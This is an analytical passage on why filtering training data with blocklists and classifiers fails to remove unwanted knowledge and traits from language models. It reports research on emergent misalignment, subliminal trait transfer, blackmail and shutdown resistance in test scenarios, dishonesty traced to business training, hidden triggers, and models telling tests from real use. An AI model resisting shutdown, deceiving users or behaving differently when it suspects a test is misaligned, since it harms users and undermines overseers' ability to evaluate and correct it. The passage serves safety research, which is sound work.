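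*Teaching Claude Why* adds training data instead of deleting science fiction about misbehaving AI. The added data consists of generated documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave) and stories about AIs that behave admirably. In one experiment, this data reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, and Anthropic has used the paper's methods for every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

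Anthropic's result looks more encouraging than OpenAI's, but the experiments differ. Anthropic's documents explain a whole character and the reasons for its decisions, while OpenAI used the narrower scenarios from *Alignment Pretraining*. Anthropic also combined the documents with safety training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that documents about a model's intended values can change what it learns from later fine-tuning. Two models with the same fine-tuning adopted different values depending on which documents they had been trained on beforehand.

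Kutasov and colleagues also tried something close to filtering at the fine-tuning stage. They generated about 10,000 examples in which an AI could reach a goal by unethical means, and used a language model to keep only those in which it resisted. Training on these lowered the rate of misbehavior in similar tests only from 22% to 15%. The filtered examples showed the model correct actions but gave few reasons for them. When they also prompted the AI to reason about its values while generating the examples, the rate fell to about 3%.

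*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) found that deleting harmful actions from an agent's fine-tuning data also failed to remove the misalignment. The data had been generated with instructions to behave badly, and the tendency apparently remained in the actions that looked harmless.

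## Meaning that survives without the listed words

Deleting every text that contains a listed word doesn't delete every text with the same meaning. Writers can misspell the word, use another language, hint at the idea or rephrase it. A model may also work out a fact that none of the remaining texts states. The further the content is from the listed words, the less a longer list helps.

### Misspellings, other languages and hints

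Misspelled words are the easiest case to handle. C4 still contains swear words that writers respelled or partly hid with asterisks, but a developer can add common variants to the list. Other languages take more work because each one needs its own list.

Euphemisms are harder to filter because they consist of ordinary words. In their 2026 audit, Stranisci and colleagues found an escort advertisement that offered a "courteous, respectful man" a "very exclusive service". Both word lists and both classifier filters let it through, although two of the three guardrails classified it as unsafe. Of 257,210 sentences that none of the four filters flagged, the guardrail MD-Judge marked 2,948 (just over 1%) as toxic or demeaning.

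That figure isn't a miss rate. MD-Judge also makes mistakes, and the students who checked a sample of guardrail decisions would have kept most of the flagged sentences. The sentences also came from documents in which a filter had flagged a different sentence, so a filter that deletes whole documents would have removed many of them.

People can often express hatred without special vocabulary, too. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), a review of the field, lists stereotypes, sarcasm, irony and metaphor among the ways they do so. One of its examples, a comment ending in "Chop Chop", attacks a woman through a stereotype about women without using a distinctive keyword. *Latent Hatred* (2021) sorts such messages into six classes and warns that even advanced classifiers may miss them if trained without examples of them.

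Measuring how many implicit insults a word list misses is partly circular. According to *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022), researchers have usually called abuse implicit if it contains no slurs or profanity, so a complete list of slurs and profanity misses all of it by definition. The list's overall recall then depends on how common implicit abuse is. If s is the share of hateful texts that are implicit, and r is the list's recall on the others,

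recall = (1 − s) × r

If half of hateful texts are implicit and a list of slurs catches 90% of the rest, the list's recall is 45%, and adding more slurs can't raise it above 50%. The share of hateful web text that is implicit is uncertain. Twitch's AutoMod, which relies heavily on slurs to detect hate, missed 78% of hateful messages even on its strictest setting, but people may hint more in a moderated chat than on their own web pages.

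### Reworded test questions

Paraphrase is easier to study in decontamination, another kind of filtering. Developers test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, and a model that has seen the questions in training gets a misleadingly high score. Developers therefore delete texts that share a long string with a test question before training. OpenAI looked for runs of 13 matching words or tokens for GPT-3 and 50 matching characters for GPT-4. This is a keyword filter with very long keywords, but its targets are known exactly, and the test score shows whether the model learned from the texts that remained.

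In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 13 billion parameters on test questions that a language model had reworded. Scores rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU, from 28.7% to 95.3% on school mathematics, and from 36.0% to 81.1% on a programming test where GPT-4 scored 67.0%. A search for matching runs of ten words detected none of the reworded questions the researchers checked. Training on Chinese translations raised the MMLU score to 80.9%, so a keyword list that covers only English can miss text in other languages that teaches a model to answer in English.

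These experiments show what is possible rather than what usually happens, because the researchers trained the MMLU models on the reworded test for 16 passes. But they also found rewordings in real training data. One collection of mathematics problems has "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?" in its test set and "How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?" in its training set.

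In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of OLMo 3 for semantic duplicates, which they define as training examples that differ in wording from a test question but teach a model enough to solve it. A program converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a language model judged the closest matches. They found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the harder problems from the competition site CodeForces.

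The researchers then tested how many of these duplicates the published string-matching methods would have removed.

| Method | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's 13-gram match | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| GPT-4's 50-character match | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| OLMo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All tested methods together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

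The rates would probably be higher on raw web text, because OLMo's developers had already decontaminated their data. Whatever gets past one string filter is likely to get past similar ones. The definition of a duplicate is also broad. It covers, for example, an ordinary function for flattening a nested list, which might appear in any Python course. Removing all such text would remove a good part of what a model needs to learn programming.

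### The effect at realistic rates

Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP question. To test the effect of this rate, they used MuSR, a reasoning benchmark for which they had found no duplicates in OLMo's data. They generated four reworded versions of each of 125 questions and replaced 500 of the 10,000 ordinary examples in a fine-tuning set with these texts. After ten passes through the set, the three models they tested scored 13 to 17 percentage points higher on those questions than models trained on clean data. They also scored 10 to 11 points higher on 125 other MuSR questions that had no duplicates in the set.

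So the models learned something about the whole test from the rewordings, not just the answers to particular questions. On the questions without duplicates, exact copies of the first 125 questions helped the two Qwen models about as much as rewordings did, but didn't help OLMo 3 at all. A developer who deleted the exact copies and kept the rewordings would have removed little of the effect.

The effect varies a lot between benchmarks. On a set of logic puzzles, semantic duplicates barely changed the score, and the most heavily altered ones lowered it by almost nine points. Part of OLMo 3's gain on MuSR came from the comparison model getting worse during training. The MuSR result may not hold for every kind of content, but it shows that string matching can leave in the data most of what a model would have learned from the deleted text.

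The parallel with blocklists is imperfect because a blocklist usually contains single words and short phrases. One mathematics question that Yang and colleagues reworded is about a woman who sells her ducks' eggs. The new version shares no ten-word string with the original but still contains "ducks", "eggs" and "muffins". A blocklist with "ducks" on it would catch both versions, along with every other page about ducks. Short keywords catch more paraphrases than long strings do, but they also delete more harmless text.

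Yang and colleagues found a better compromise in a two-stage filter. A similarity search picks the training texts closest to each test question, and GPT-4 decides whether they are rewordings. The filter's F1 score was at least 0.94 in all their tests on reworded and translated questions. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that fragments of solutions and discussions of a question can also give away the answer, so even a perfect search for rewordings wouldn't remove every source of the answer.

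### Working out a fact that no text states

A model can sometimes learn a fact even if the developer has removed every text that states it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this by giving five cities, including Paris, code names such as "City 50337". They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 short examples per city, each giving the distance or direction between the code-named city and a known one at least 2,000 kilometers away.

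In one example, City 50337 was 16,900 kilometers from Sydney, which only narrows its location to a huge circle on the globe. The distance to a second city gives another circle, which crosses the first at no more than two points, and a third distance is usually enough to tell which point is correct. A filter that searched for "Paris" would have kept every example about City 50337.

The fine-tuned models correctly named the city a code name stood for 56% of the time on average, without any written reasoning. They could also use the inference to choose between local foods and those of neighboring countries, assigning a 57% probability to the right one. GPT-3.5 essentially failed at the task when given up to 200 of the examples in its prompt instead of being fine-tuned on them. The fine-tuned models had therefore probably inferred the locations during training, not while answering.

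In another task, the models saw only the results of single coin flips and had to learn how biased the coin was. It takes at least 122 flips to tell a 70% chance of heads from an 80% chance with reasonable confidence. The models weren't very accurate, but those trained on the 80% coin consistently gave "80%" a higher probability than those trained on the 70% coin.

The city experiment is less alarming than it may seem for a developer who wants to remove dangerous knowledge. GPT-3.5 had already learned where Paris was and what people eat there, and only had to connect a new label to that information. A model that had never been trained on text about Paris couldn't have named it. The training data also made the inference unusually easy, with thousands of examples about each city in nearly the same format. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to make the much more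 complex inferences that would matter for safety.

The ability to combine scattered facts may grow with better models. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them, though the two models may differ in more than size. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the comparison doesn't show how well the models of 2026 would do. Current models often reason in writing before they answer, which the experiment didn't allow and which should make the facts easier to combine.

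*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reports on models that learned only to choose risky options but could then describe themselves as risky. According to *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), models learn more from a source if other training texts confirm its claims.

### Deleting the sentences that state a fact

An ablation with small models gives a better idea of how often facts survive in ordinary text. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia and tested it on simple facts, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. For each fact the model had learned, they deleted every sentence that named both things the fact connected, such as Warsaw and Poland. If one name was fairly rare, they also deleted the sentences that contained only that name. Then they trained a new model on the remaining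 text.

The fall in average accuracy, from 20.5% to 17.3%, understates the filter's effect. The first model had learned about 660 of the 3,221 facts, and the second failed on 261 of these, or about 40%. The average fell less because the second model also got some facts right that the first had missed. For example, without the sentences about Warsaw, it was less likely to give Warsaw as the capital of another country. On a second collection, the filter removed 52 of about 113 learned facts, or 46%.

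Models still got more than half of the facts right after the filter deleted nearly every sentence that stated them. The filter may have missed some sentences that used unusual forms of a name. A model can also make a good guess from related facts or from how often each possible answer occurs. The researchers trained only one model per setting, so chance explains some of the changes in both directions.

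Filtering worked better on grammar. The same team used a program that analyzes sentence structure to delete four grammatical patterns, such as the use of "himself" to refer back to "the boy". With enough training data, models trained on unfiltered text learned the patterns, while those trained on filtered text did no better than chance on three of the four. But earlier experiments the team cites gave conflicting results on whether models can learn a deleted pattern from related sentences.

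### Why larger models may be harder to filter

A word list works best if a model learns each behavior from texts that share words with it. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, examined whether this is true of Anthropic's research models. An influence function estimates how much one training text contributed to a particular output. In simplified form, the influence of a text z is

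influence = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z)

Here f is the log probability of the output, L(z) is the loss on the text and ∇, as before, is the direction of fastest increase. The influence is high if training on z, which lowers L(z), also makes the output more probable. The matrix H corrects for how sharply the loss on the rest of the training data rises when the model's parameters change in each direction.

One output was an AI assistant's reply that it didn't consent to being shut down and would prefer to continue existing. In an 810-million-parameter model, the 20 most influential texts all shared short strings with the reply. They included a history of Anglican bishops and an article on Israeli coalition politics, which happened to contain words such as "existing" or "continue". In a 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential text was a scene from a novel in which the ship's computer Hal wants its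 crew to stay. Another influential text was about a man close to dying of thirst in the desert.

A blocklist meant to remove an AI's resistance to shutdown might include "Hal", but it would be unlikely to catch the text about the man in the desert. If larger models learn a behavior from texts that share only a theme with it, the same list will miss more of the texts they learn from. For simple facts, however, the most influential texts often stated the answer, whatever the model's size. This fits Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering out medical text had a greater effect on larger models. Scale is probably a bigger problem for filters that target dispositions than for those that target specialist knowledge.

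The evidence comes from a small number of chosen outputs from models that had only been pretrained. Influence functions also only approximate the effect of deleting a text and retraining the model.

The findings of Grosse and colleagues also suggest that the behaviors come from many texts that each contribute a little, which is discouraging for any filter that deletes a small number of texts. For the outputs they examined, the top 1% of texts accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence. In the largest model, adding a copy of a single text rarely raised the probability of an output by more than about a tenth.

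### Finding the responsible texts without a list

Data attribution methods, which trace a model's output back to training texts, could in principle replace the blocklist. A developer would collect examples of the unwanted behavior, rank all training texts by their influence on it, delete the highest-ranked ones and train a new model. Nobody would have to guess which words matter, and the method could find the story about the desert.

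The main obstacle is the compute required. Scoring a text takes about as much compute as training on it once, so scoring a whole collection takes about as much as another pass of pretraining. Developers can reduce the compute per behavior by scoring each text for dozens of outputs at once. Even so, Grosse and colleagues searched only about 10 million passages of 512 tokens for most of their results. Those passages total about 5 billion tokens, or 0.02% of the amount Reflection used to train Beam.

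The rankings are also unreliable. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed poorly on most tasks. One reason the researchers give is that a change in a model's parameters doesn't always lead to a matching change in its behavior. If so, even an exact calculation could pick the wrong texts.

Sindlinger and colleagues could check the rankings directly because they knew which sentences contained each grammatical pattern or fact. They tested three ways of calculating influence on samples of about 5 million sentences. For the easiest grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained it. For words such as "himself", the best result was 30%, while a keyword search reached 100%. For facts, at most 35% of the top ten named both things the fact connected.

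These figures are far better than chance, and some of the apparent errors may be correct. Many of the sentences that lacked the pattern were still related to it, as "the boy hurt his knee" is to "the boy hurt himself", and a model may learn from them. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top-ranked sentences for facts contained only one of the two names, which could help explain why so many facts survived the deletion of sentences with both. But a developer can't easily tell a sentence the model learned from from one that got a high score by accident, and deleting every sentence that mentions France would lose a lot of other information just to remove one fact about it.

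For now, attribution is more useful for learning what kind of text teaches a behavior than for choosing which documents to delete. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) likewise argues that attribution's special value is explanation, and that researchers should judge it by whether it improves decisions about pretraining. A developer could read the top-ranked texts from a sample, notice that many describe someone pleading to stay alive, and train a classifier to find that theme in the whole collection.

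## Traits learned from text that never mentions them

Some training data has no theme for a classifier to find. The number lists that pass on a preference for owls are one example. Models have also produced hostile responses after training on computer code that expressed no hostility. People who read such data often can't tell how it will affect a model either.

### Insecure code and broad misbehavior

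In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with code that contained security flaws. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. This was the first known case of emergent misalignment.

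In the usual test, the model answers eight open questions many times each. A second model, the judge, rates each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment. The coherence threshold is there to exclude nonsense.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that in two controls from the original experiment, the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when it was insecure but the data presented it as educational. Flawed code alone therefore isn't enough to cause it. The effect seems to depend on whether the answer implies an assistant that helps a student who asked for an example or one that slips a flaw into someone's program.

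The educational version of the dataset presumably mentions security flaws openly, so a keyword filter that blocks "vulnerability" would delete the harmless data and keep the data that causes the misbehavior.

### How strong the effect is

The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model for programming. It is often weak in other models. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) cites an experiment in which misaligned code led to 4.01% misaligned answers. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on insecure code for a single pass, and the average rate of misaligned answers to the usual eight questions was 0.00.

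That zero doesn't mean the training had no effect, because eight questions cover very little. Domingues and colleagues built a larger test with 3,202 items on eight kinds of misbehavior, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). They excluded items from the same field as the training data, since a model that learned to give bad medical advice will obviously give more of it. If r is the rate of a behavior before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after it, they report

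shift = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

which is 0 if nothing changed and 1 if the model now always misbehaves. On this measure, insecure code produced an average shift of 0.18 in discrimination. A dataset of wrong mathematics answers also scored 0.00 on the eight questions but shifted deception by 0.31.

The table averages results over 13 datasets known or expected to cause emergent misalignment. Capability is the change, in percentage points, on three tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions.

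| Model | Average shift | Shift in deception | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

The same data can thus badly damage one model and barely change another. The deception figures look worse than they are, because the original models already gave deceptive answers to 46% to 70% of these test items. A shift of 0.4 raises a 50% rate of deceptive answers to 70%. Part of Ministral's high score may also come from lost ability rather than a change in disposition.

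The result for Qwen3.8-27B may be due more to the training method than to the model. Domingues and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of all of a model's parameters. In this model, the add-on reached the attention components of only 16 of the 64 layers.

For 12 of the 13 datasets, the researchers also trained each model on the same prompts with good answers. Those models barely shifted, so the bad answers caused the change, not the prompts or fine-tuning itself. But each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, so the variation between runs is unknown.

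### Whether the effect is predictable

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization from the training data. Before fine-tuning each model, they recorded its activations on the training prompts and on 822 prompts that people had sent to chatbots. They then fine-tuned the model and had a judge score how harmful its answers to the 822 prompts were.

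Answers became more harmful the closer a prompt's activations had been to the average for the training prompts. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that harm always fell as distance grew. In the original models it was −0.07. A developer could therefore estimate in advance which requests a dataset will affect most, and test those first.

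The same researchers changed the format of several datasets while keeping the content the same, for example by rewriting bad medical advice as small computer programs that return it. This reduced the rate of misaligned answers from models trained on the data by 52.5% on average. So even a filter that correctly classified each text by its meaning would not accurately predict how much damage training on that text does.

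Li and colleagues also reject the popular explanation that the model takes on a generally evil persona. When they instructed models to be evil, the harm did not vary with distance from the training data in the same way. This is good evidence that the instructed behavior differs from the trained one, but it doesn't rule out a milder persona account, in which training makes a bad character more likely on some prompts than on others.

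Fine-tuning on data with no harmful content can also make a model give misaligned answers. *Position* reports that models fine-tuned on aesthetic preferences did so 5.88% of the time, and models fine-tuned on scatological preferences 4.52% of the time. Li and colleagues give an example of this kind of aesthetic data, in which the assistant admits to "a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos", and no sensible blocklist would include a word like "recorder".

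These percentages exclude incoherent answers, which made up 282 of the 1,200 answers from the model trained on aesthetic preferences. Fine-tuning had evidently damaged that model, and a judge may sometimes mistake a confused answer for a malicious one.

### Outdated bird names

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on harmless data, outdated names for birds. The model began to behave as though it were living in the nineteenth century. It had presumably learned in pretraining who used such names and when, and it generalized from the names to the period.

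A developer who noticed the problem could probably fix it with a blocklist of old bird names. But nobody would think of this list before seeing the behavior, and it wouldn't help if the next dataset used old names for cities or diseases. A blocklist of words associated with the behavior itself, such as "telegraph" or "Queen Victoria", would match nothing in the data.

### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning, discovered by Alex Cloud and colleagues, transmits a trait through data that seems to contain no hint of it, unlike the old bird names, which hint at their period. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the procedure. A teacher model receives an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats" and then continues sequences of numbers, for example "845, 778, 982". The researchers remove anything that refers to the trait and fine-tune a student model on the rest.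 When asked for its favorite animal, the student sometimes names the cat, and one answered "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. In these experiments, a keyword filter could catch every reference to cats, flag nothing else, and still not stop the preference from spreading.

### The argument from shared initialization

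Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the teacher and student having started from the same parameters. The core of their argument is simple algebra.

Suppose that both models start with parameters θ, and that the teacher then takes a small training step d that makes it fonder of owls. Let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on some text change when its parameters change. On that text, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student learns to imitate the teacher there, and training reduces the squared difference between their outputs with step size η, its parameters move by

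Δ = ηJᵀ(Jd)

The dot product of this movement with the teacher's step shows whether the student moves the same way:

d · Δ = η|Jd|²

A square is never negative, so whether the text is about owls or consists of numbers, the student moves toward the teacher or, at worst, sideways. Since d was the direction that most increased the teacher's preference for owls, any movement along it also slightly increases the student's.

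If the student started from different parameters, its own matrix would replace Jᵀ in the first formula. The dot product would no longer be a square and could just as well be negative. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting points, as the argument would suggest.

The algebra holds only for small steps and for a student that imitates the teacher's full output probabilities. In the experiments, the student usually trains only on numbers sampled from the teacher. The algebra also doesn't literally describe a teacher instructed to like cats, since the instruction doesn't change its parameters.

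### Transfer between different models

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested whether the shared starting point is necessary. They used small pretrained models from the Pythia and OLMo families, which have published versions that differ in initial parameters, the order of the training data or the data itself. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal and trained students on the teachers' filtered numbers. Control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

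The table's second column shows how many students gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did. The other columns show, for those students only, how many percentage points higher the probability was than the matching control's.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia, same start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
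| Pythia, different start, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo, same start, different data | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| OLMo, different start, same data | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

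Transfer occurred in every row more often than expected by chance, so a shared starting point isn't necessary. But transfer was usually far weaker between different models, and the medians overstate it in those rows because they leave out the many students that stayed within the range of the controls. Sharing the starting point increased transfer more than sharing the data order did in Pythia, but it made no clear difference in OLMo, which the algebra doesn't explain.

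The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required so much training on numbers that the students became worse at predicting ordinary text, which a developer would notice. The training did little damage to OLMo models, but it also changed their preferences less.

Tang and colleagues also found transfer in a Pythia model when they trained all its parameters, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation, although the title *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* suggests it is.

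### Filtering by statistics

If the words in the data don't reveal the trait, other properties might. Tang and colleagues tested how much of the preference could be passed on through number frequencies. They counted how often the teacher began a sequence with each number, then replaced all the numbers in an unbiased model's sequences with random draws at those frequencies. These sequences had no meaningful order and no connection to the prompt.

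In the Pythia models, these random numbers kept 40% to 92% of the original transfer. In the OLMo models, where the researchers tested only a preference for elephants, they kept 5% to 36%. In earlier experiments with GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma, shuffling the teacher's numbers across its answers removed most of the transfer. Models seem to differ in how much of the signal lies in the frequencies of the numbers and how much in their order.

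A statistical filter could therefore measure a difference, at least in some models. If an unbiased model writes a certain number 1% of the time and the teacher writes it 1.2% of the time, a collection of 100,000 numbers from the teacher would contain about 1,200 copies instead of 1,000, which is easy to detect. But a single list of ten numbers is too short to show the difference, so a filter that checks one document at a time couldn't identify any to delete. A developer would have to rebalance the whole collection or discard it.

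Detecting a shift in number frequencies also isn't enough to predict what the student will learn. Almost any fine-tuning or instruction changes a model's number frequencies a little, usually for harmless reasons. In the Pythia models, the frequencies were sufficient for 40% to 92% of the transfer, but correcting them might remove less than that, because the order of the numbers may carry some of the same information. In the OLMo models, most of the transfer depended on something other than the frequencies, so a filter that compared only frequencies would miss it.

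Numbers are also unusually easy to analyze statistically. Ordinary prose has far more features that could carry a trait, and a developer would have to know which ones to compare.

A simpler precaution is to take training data from a teacher unrelated to the student. The table suggests that this removes most of the effect when the student trains on stored text. This matters to developers who reuse a model's answers as training examples, as OpenAI did before GPT-5.5.

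### A word list applied to probabilities

The precaution is less reliable for another common method, on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probability for every possible next token. The student adjusts its probabilities to match. Tang and colleagues screened the text for the animal's name and related words, but the preference still passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 of the 30, the unrelated teacher passed on more of its preference than a teacher built from the student's own starting model.

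The trait transfers partly because the teacher can rate "bear" as a likely next word even where the student writes something else. A filter can't find the word because it never appears in the text, but the student still learns from the probability the teacher gives it. In one version of the experiment, the student learned only from the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position. When the researchers excluded 43 tokens that spell animal names, transfer fell sharply. A little remained when teacher and student came from the same model, and almost none when a Pythia model taught another more than twice its size.

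So a word list can still help in this setting if the developer applies it to the probabilities as well as the text. It works only for traits the developer can already name.

### Datasets that look ordinary

A careful developer might reject number sequences or insecure code because they would look odd in a chatbot's training data, even without knowing what they do. Ye and colleagues, at Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, found that data that reads like normal post-training examples can have similar effects. They found 6,575 such datasets, each with about 150 questions and answers, that changed one of eight behaviors in a small model. The behaviors included resisting shutdown, threatening the user and writing as though in the nineteenth century.

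In one dataset, people ask everyday questions and get unremarkable answers. A model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

Twenty-five machine-learning researchers were then asked to read some of the datasets and choose the effect from the list of eight. Four failed an attention check. The other 21 made 168 predictions and were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was right 86% of the time on the same datasets.

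Chance is as high as 50% because most of the datasets changed several behaviors, and naming any of them counted as correct. If the only correct answer is the behavior for which the researchers selected the dataset, the human readers were right 21% of the time and the model 57%, compared with 12.5% by chance. Most of the model's other correct answers named resistance to shutdown, an effect of 67% of the datasets. A reader who always gave that answer would have scored above the human average.

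Even so, the model did much better than the human readers by either count, which suggests that models could help check data before training. But every dataset in the test had a side effect, and the readers knew this, so the test didn't measure how often the model would raise a false alarm. A developer with many datasets, most of them harmless, would also need to know that rate.

The effects were often modest, and some did not reappear when the researchers trained again on the same data. But the effects carried over to other models fairly well. Of the 6,575 datasets, 72% had the same effect on all five other models tested, which ranged from 1 to 14 billion parameters. Among the datasets whose effect several models had failed to predict, 53% did.

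Other researchers have shown that someone can sometimes deliberately plant a trait in a model with data that passes both keyword filters and model-based checks.

### Business training and Claude Opus 4.7

The best-documented case from a commercial model appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had trained the previous model, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in resisting other AI systems that try to cheat it. Anthropic found that this training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty" and left it out for Opus 4.8.

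Ye and colleagues say the cause was a dataset, but Anthropic mentions only training and discusses it alongside "training environments". If the model learned from rewards in simulated business deals, there may have been no stored text to filter. Even if there was, the obvious keywords would have been "supplier" and "price", which have nothing to do with lying.

Removing the training also hurt performance in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500. At the highest effort setting, Opus 4.7 finished with $10,937 and Opus 4.8 with $2,992. Opus 4.8 no longer showed its predecessor's misconduct, but it fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals. A crude blocklist causes similar collateral loss, although here Anthropic removed a whole part of the training. Anthropic says it is working on a way to restore the business skills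 without the dishonesty.

Anthropic published no ablation, and the two models differ in many other ways. So outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's statement that the training contributed to the dishonesty, and nobody can say how much it contributed.

### How common such effects are

Nobody has measured how often ordinary training data has a surprising side effect. Ye and colleagues list 90 datasets from five earlier studies, but researchers made nearly all of them in order to study the effect. Ye and colleagues take the size of their own collection as a sign that such datasets are not rare coincidences. It is fair to conclude that many exist, but because they searched for them deliberately, the size of the collection can't be used to estimate how likely an ordinary dataset is to have such an effect.

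The controls in the study by Domingues and colleagues offer some reassurance. Fine-tuning on good answers to the same narrow prompts caused almost no broad misbehavior in any of the eight models, and most commercial fine-tuning data is presumably more like those controls than like insecure code. But the study tested for eight kinds of misbehavior, and a model can change in ways that nobody thought to measure. For example, a model fine-tuned on odd bird names would probably have passed the same tests.

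The outcome may also depend on incidental properties of the model. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), training on the same insecure code made some snapshots from a pretraining run more misaligned and others slightly safer. If the direction of an effect can change between snapshots, there is no single answer to how common the effect is for a given dataset.

The Opus 4.7 case shows that the problem can get through a large developer's normal checks. It is only one case, but companies have little reason to publish such findings, so the small number of public examples is weak evidence that such cases are rare. Weak side effects are probably common, and serious ones from ordinary data are probably unusual, though there is little evidence for the second claim.

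### Testing the trained model

A developer who can't recognize the harmful data can instead look for the behavior in the model. Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.8 show what this involves at a large company. An automated review sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from the model's training and looked for surprising behavior. In a separate audit, two other models each put Opus 4.8 through about 1,300 simulated situations, and a judge model scored the results on several dozen traits.

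Such an audit doesn't depend on knowing where a trait came from, so it would work equally well for dishonesty learned from business training, insecure code or numbers. But it can only find behavior that its situations bring out. With two investigators, each situation gets about two sessions. If a model misbehaves in only one of the 1,300 situations, and only one time in ten in that situation, the audit has an 81% chance of missing the misbehavior.

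Small differences in wording can also change how harmful a model's answers are. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of the eight standard questions, which hardly changed their meaning. Across 200 variants, the average harmfulness of a misaligned model's answers varied by 51 to 74 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model. A test that uses only one wording of a question may happen to use one that draws harmless answers. Domingues and colleagues also cite work in which common countermeasures only hid emergent misalignment. The model passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt contained a particular trigger.

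Capable models can also tell tests from real use. The UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.8 could distinguish real usage from artificial copies of the same tasks with 79% accuracy. Anthropic later tested Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in a simulation of an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 had taken harmful actions. Both newer models acted harmfully much less often, though still at rates the company found concerning, and only after stating that the situation was simulated. What they would have done if they had believed it was real is unclear.

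Before adding a new dataset to an expensive model's training, a developer can fine-tune a small model on that dataset alone and compare it with a copy trained on ordinary data. This is a small-scale filtering ablation, and it takes little compute because post-training datasets are small. The rate at which Ye and colleagues' effects carried over suggests that a small model would reveal many of them, but the effects that are hardest to predict carried over least. The test also depends on choosing a small model that reacts to the data, since a developer using Qwen3.8-27B with LoRA would have cleared all 13 of the datasets that Domingues and colleagues tested.

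For subliminal learning, even a sensitive trial model may give misleading results. Tang and colleagues found that transfer between two models can be much stronger in one direction than the other, and that some snapshots of a model pass on preferences well but acquire them poorly. The trial model therefore needs to be as close as possible to the one the developer intends to train, ideally an earlier copy of it.

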